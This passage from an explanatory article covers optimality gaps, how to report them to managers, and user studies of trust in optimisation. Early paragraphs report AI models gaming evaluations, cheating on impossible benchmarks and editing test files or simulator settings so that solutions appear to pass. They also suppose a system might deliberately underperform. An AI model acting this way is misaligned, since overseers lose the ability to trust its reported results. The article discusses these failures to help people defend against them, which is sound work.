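If the system then improves, the first result fell short of the optimum, but the improvement doesn't show why. A system that was deliberately holding back might also do better once it learned that the overseer knew what was possible. In Claude's case, an honest mistake seems more likely because most people make the same one.

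A target can also be too easy. Qu and colleagues scored the previous best of 1,363 cycles as 1.0. An agent working alone levelled off at 1,350, slightly better than that, while four agents working together reached 1,103. The scoring may not have caused the single agent to level off, but an overseer should still describe such a target as the best result so far, not the optimum.

A target that nobody has reached carries a different risk, because it may be impossible to meet. If the optimum is 950 cycles and the overseer demands 900, a system can appear to succeed only by cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

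Models may cheat even when the target is achievable. Anthropic (2026) reports in the instructions for the public test that every solution below 1,300 cycles it received on the first day was invalid, because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. In Anthropic's example of how this can happen, a model finds that the simulator supports several processor cores and writes a program to use them. When the program gets no faster, the model "fixes" the setting that limits the chip to one core.

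Anthropic asks entrants to confirm that the test files are unchanged. Paradigm uses the submitted code only to generate a list of instructions. Its own simulator then runs them on nine random sets of data, and the official score is the worst of the nine counts. An overseer who isn't sure a target is achievable should also tell the system so, and accept an honest report that it fell short.

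## Reporting a gap to people who are not experts

The manager who decides whether to use a delivery plan usually hasn't calculated the bound and may see only one figure in a summary. Suppose the AI system's plan costs 1,000 euros a day, the company's old plan costs 1,200, and no plan can cost less than 900. Whoever writes the summary can describe this result in at least five ways.

### Five headlines for the same plan

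The last two columns of the table show how each headline would change if the bound were weaker or the old plan were worse. The AI system's plan costs 1,000 euros throughout.

| Headline | Calculation | Result | With a bound of 600 | With an old plan of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap divided by the bound | 100/900 | 11.1% | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| Gap divided by the solution's value | 100/1,000 | 10% | 40% | 10% |
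| Ratio to the limit | 900/1,000 | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of the distance from baseline to bound closed | 200/300 | 67% | 33% | 91% |
| Improvement factor (for run times, the speedup) | 1,200/1,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |

If a plan costs 1,000 euros and the lower bound is 900 euros, the gap is 100 euros. Dividing the gap by the plan's cost gives the most useful percentage for a budget, because the company can save at most 10% of what the plan costs. Dividing by the bound gives about 11%, which makes the same gap look larger. Neither percentage shows how much of the gap the company could actually save. The bound is 90% of the plan's cost, which means that the optimum may be anywhere from 90% to 100% of that cost, though readers may mistake the 90% for an exam mark.

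The share of the distance closed rises from 67% to 91% if the old plan was worse, so a supplier who wants a good headline has a reason to choose a poor baseline. The SOL score for GPU kernels is based on this share. The improvement factor has the same weakness and also leaves out the bound.

Optimisation programs also calculate the percentage differently. According to a reply in *Weird result in GAP with negative best objective values*, a thread on Gurobi's forum, Gurobi divides the gap by the solution's value, SCIP by the smaller of the value and the bound, and GAMS by the larger. (GAMS is a program for writing optimisation problems and passing them to solvers.) All three ignore minus signs. For the delivery plan, Gurobi and GAMS would give 10% and SCIP 11.1%.

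If a company records profits as negative costs, a plan might have a value of −800 and a bound of −900. Gurobi then reports a gap of 12.5%, and GAMS reports 11.1%. In *Difference in relative gap calculation*, a user asked why a single run had ended with two different gaps, one in Gurobi's log and the other in GAMS's summary.

Percentages are especially misleading when the objective is close to zero. Gurobi warns that the percentage gap can rise after the solver finds a better solution. Suppose a solver is minimizing delivery costs minus customers' fees, its current plan has a value of 100 euros, and the lower bound is −50 euros. The gap is 150 euros, or 150% of the plan's value. If the solver then finds a plan with a value of 10 euros, the gap falls to 60 euros, but the percentage rises to 600%. A report for non-experts should therefore give the gap in euros first.

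### Three common misreadings

A manager may take a gap of 20% to mean that the company can save 20%. If a plan costs 1,000 euros and the gap is 20% of the bound, the bound is about 833 euros, so the company can save at most 167 euros, or 16.7% of the plan's cost, and possibly nothing. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) shows a solver's run on a problem of switching power lines on and off. The solver found the optimum after about 57 seconds but ran for nearly 120, so for the last minute the whole gap came from a bound that was too low.

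A gap applies only to the problem as someone wrote it down, but some managers think a small gap means that the system solved the right problem. For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who build optimisation models for companies and other organisations. The interviewees said that clients' first descriptions of a problem were often vague or even contradictory, and that they needed repeated conversations to work out the real goals and rules.

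Workers may also know things that the formulas leave out. At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and how to fill it. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2021) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. This slowed packing overall, but some packers did so because they had more information than the algorithm and found better solutions. The researchers then built a version that accounted for packers' likely changes and randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the packages it targeted, the new algorithm reduced the share that packers switched to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. An optimality gap for the old algorithm would not have shown this room for improvement.

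Ranking solutions to different problems by their gaps is also a mistake. Suppose two depots each have a plan that costs 1,000 euros. The northern depot's optimum is 985 and its bound is 980, so its gap is 2%. The southern depot's plan is optimal, but its bound is only 893, so its gap is 12%. A director who saw only the gaps would send the experts to the southern depot, even though only the northern depot's plan can be improved.

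### What studies of users have found

No published experiment appears to have tested how well non-experts understand optimality gaps. The closest evidence comes from *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2018), which found virtually no earlier research on trust in optimisation systems. In its experiment, 28 people rated routes for electricians visiting customers. Half had some experience with optimisation or similar routing problems. One simulated solver returned the best routes the researchers had found, and another returned routes 30% worse. Participants saw each solver with and without a chart of the route distance falling during the search. The researchers scaled the charts so that the curves had similar slopes.

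The chart significantly raised trust in the poor solver but not in the good one. Of the 28 participants, 5 trusted the poor solver more than the good one without the chart and 13 did with it, including several of the more experienced participants. One person found it convincing that the curve was "clearly dropping down". But a falling curve shows only that a search has improved on its own earlier results, so a report that includes such a curve should also draw the bound on the chart.

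In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups and added a solver whose routes were 15% worse than the best. The first group could only look at the routes. The second could move customers between electricians or change the order of visits. The third could also press a button to find the best order for one electrician. Five of the ten people who could only look trusted the 15% solver more than the good one, while none of the ten people with the button did.

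Trying changes yourself is a small rival search, so it has the same limits. When participants with the button found an improvement, they shortened the 30% solver's routes by an average of 10.5%, but matching the good solver would have required a 23% cut (0.30/1.30). They could therefore tell that the routes were poor, but not how poor. Both experiments were small and covered only one kind of problem, and participants faced no consequences for trusting the wrong solver.

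Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied real decisions at the fashion retailer Zara. A program recommended clearance prices that would maximise revenue, but each country's managers could overrule it. The data cover seven sales campaigns and 56 to 84 countries. In 2011 Zara began showing managers clearance revenue as a percentage of the initial stock's value at regular prices. Since clearance prices don't exceed regular ones, this percentage compares revenue with a crude upper bound. Showing it to managers had no significant effect on how often they followed the recommendations.

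A year later, Zara added each manager's own score from the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations followed by managers in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in countries where Zara owned the stores. It had been 46.4% before either change. Every manager received the new display at the same time, so this was not a randomised experiment. The study also measured whether managers followed advice, not whether they understood the score. Still, it suggests that a percentage of a limit may mean little to managers until they can compare it with a familiar figure.

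Research on advertising suggests that readers may mistake the largest possible saving for the saving they should expect. In *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*, a study for the US Federal Trade Commission, Hastak and Murphy (2012) interviewed 360 homeowners in shopping centres. Each saw one of three randomly assigned advertisements for windows. Of those who saw a promise to save "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills, 45.6% said that the advertisement promised 47%, and only 26.3% mentioned "up to". Another version added that the average owner saved about 25%, but readers' average estimate of the typical saving was still 36.2%, compared with 37.1% without that sentence. A manager who reads that a better plan could save "up to 10%" may likewise expect to save 10%.

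"At least" can cause a similar error. Teigen (2022) explains in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a research review, that listeners take a forecast of "at least 1.5 degrees" of warming to mean a value fairly close to 1.5. A manager who reads that every plan costs "at least 900 euros" may therefore assume that a plan for about 900 exists. Teigen also notes that people often take a narrow range as a sign of expertise, so they could trust a small gap too much when nobody has checked it.

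Giving both ends of the range helps only partly. *At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found in three studies that people differ widely in which values within a range they consider likely. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, people who were good with numbers made more accurate estimates overall but were more inclined to treat all values in the range as about equally likely. Two studies in *Seeing what you want to see* found that people interpret an ambiguous range to suit their own views, though less so when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A supplier might therefore assume the optimum is close to its own plan, while a competitor might assume it is close to the bound.

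Reporting the range need not reduce trust much. The University of Cambridge's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* (2020) describes experiments, including one on the BBC News website, in which numerical ranges helped readers see that a figure was uncertain, and readers still trusted the figure and its source.

Most of this research concerns forecasts and estimates, for which some values in a range are usually more likely than others. The range between a bound and a solution has no such probabilities. The studies are a good reason to explain this in words, but they don't show how many managers would misread a gap or how much an explanation would help. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), online participants judged packings of seven to nine items, but all the packings were optimal, so the experiment couldn't test whether people recognise a poor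 one.

### A one-page report

The following report for the delivery manager uses invented numbers. The plan is a fixed round that the company will repeat every working day.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which plan to use for the next 60 working days |
| Plan used until now | 1,200 euros a day |
| AI system's plan | 1,000 euros a day. A separate program confirmed that it obeys the rules. |
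| Best rival plan | 985 euros a day, from a conventional solver. The same program confirmed it. |
| Bound | No plan that meets the assumptions below can cost less than 950 euros a day. |
| Who derived the bound | A commercial solver, using formulas written by the AI system |
| What checked the bound | An independent checker confirmed the certificate. The dispatcher confirmed that the formulas allow 20 old plans. |
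| Assumptions | A van holds 100 parcels (confirmed). Each van returns to its own depot (not confirmed). |
| Possible further saving | Between 0 and 35 euros a day compared with the rival plan. Nobody knows where in this range the true figure lies, and it may be 0. |
| Cost of another day of search | 400 euros for computing and staff time |

The manager should use the rival plan for now, since it costs 15 euros a day less than the AI system's plan. The AI system's plan costs between 15 and 50 euros a day more than the optimum, but that range matters only for judging the AI system. The manager's next decision is whether to look for a plan better than the rival's, which could save up to another 35 euros a day.

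The old plan's cost gives the manager a familiar figure, as last year's score did at Zara. The possible saving starts at 0 because readers might otherwise mistake 35 euros for a forecast. The company could also let the manager move parcels between vans on a screen and see the new cost, as in the second routing experiment.

### From the report to a decision

The manager can start by calculating the most that any further search could save:

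largest possible saving = (best plan − bound) × days of use

(985 − 950) × 60 = 2,100 euros

The largest possible saving is 2,100 euros, which is more than the 400 euros another day of searching would cost, so the search might pay off. If the largest possible saving were less than 400 euros, the manager could accept the plan without estimating the chance of finding a better one. Since 400 is 19% of 2,100, another day of searching will lose money on average if the chance of finding any cheaper plan is below 19%, even if every success brings the largest possible saving. A smaller saving requires a higher chance. A search that would save 10 euros a day, or 600 in total, would need at least a 67% chance of success to break even.

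The table shows how the decision changes with the facts.

| Situation | Largest possible saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 2,100 euros | Search for another day only if the chance of success is high enough |
| The company will use the plan for only 10 days | 350 euros | Accept the plan |
| A better bound shows that no plan can cost less than 980 | 300 euros | Accept the plan |
| Vans may return to any depot, which lowers the bound to 850 | 8,100 euros | Correct the formulas and search again |

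A stronger bound doesn't make deliveries cheaper, but it can save the manager from paying for a pointless search. In this example, a bound of 979 euros would be enough, because the largest possible saving would then be 360 euros, less than the 400 euros another search costs. If the solver can work on the bound overnight for 50 euros, the manager may want to try that first. If the solver has hardly raised the bound for days, a specialist may know a better relaxation, but the specialist's fee also has to be small compared with the 2,100 euros at stake.

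The manager should check the depot rule first, because it could change the result most and a phone call to the depots may settle it. The dispatcher's test didn't cover this rule, since every van in the 20 old plans returned to its own depot. The manager should call an optimisation expert if nobody at the company can tell whether the formulas match the real rules, or if a workable plan costs less than the bound.

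The hardest number to estimate is the chance that another search will succeed. A company that solves similar problems every day can use its records. Clarke and Stellato train a neural network to predict, while the solver is running, how far its current solution is from the optimum. The solver stops when the prediction falls below a threshold. The company sets the threshold using a separate set of past problems whose optima it knows. With 99 such problems, it picks the highest threshold at which at least 95 of the runs would have stopped with a solution within 0.1% of the optimum. For a new problem of the same kind, the solution is then within 0.1% of the optimum with at least 95% probability.

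This method cut solving time by more than 60% on six families of test problems. The 95% is an average over many problems, not a guarantee for any one plan. It also holds only while new problems resemble the old ones, so the company would have to set the threshold again after opening a depot or changing its vans.
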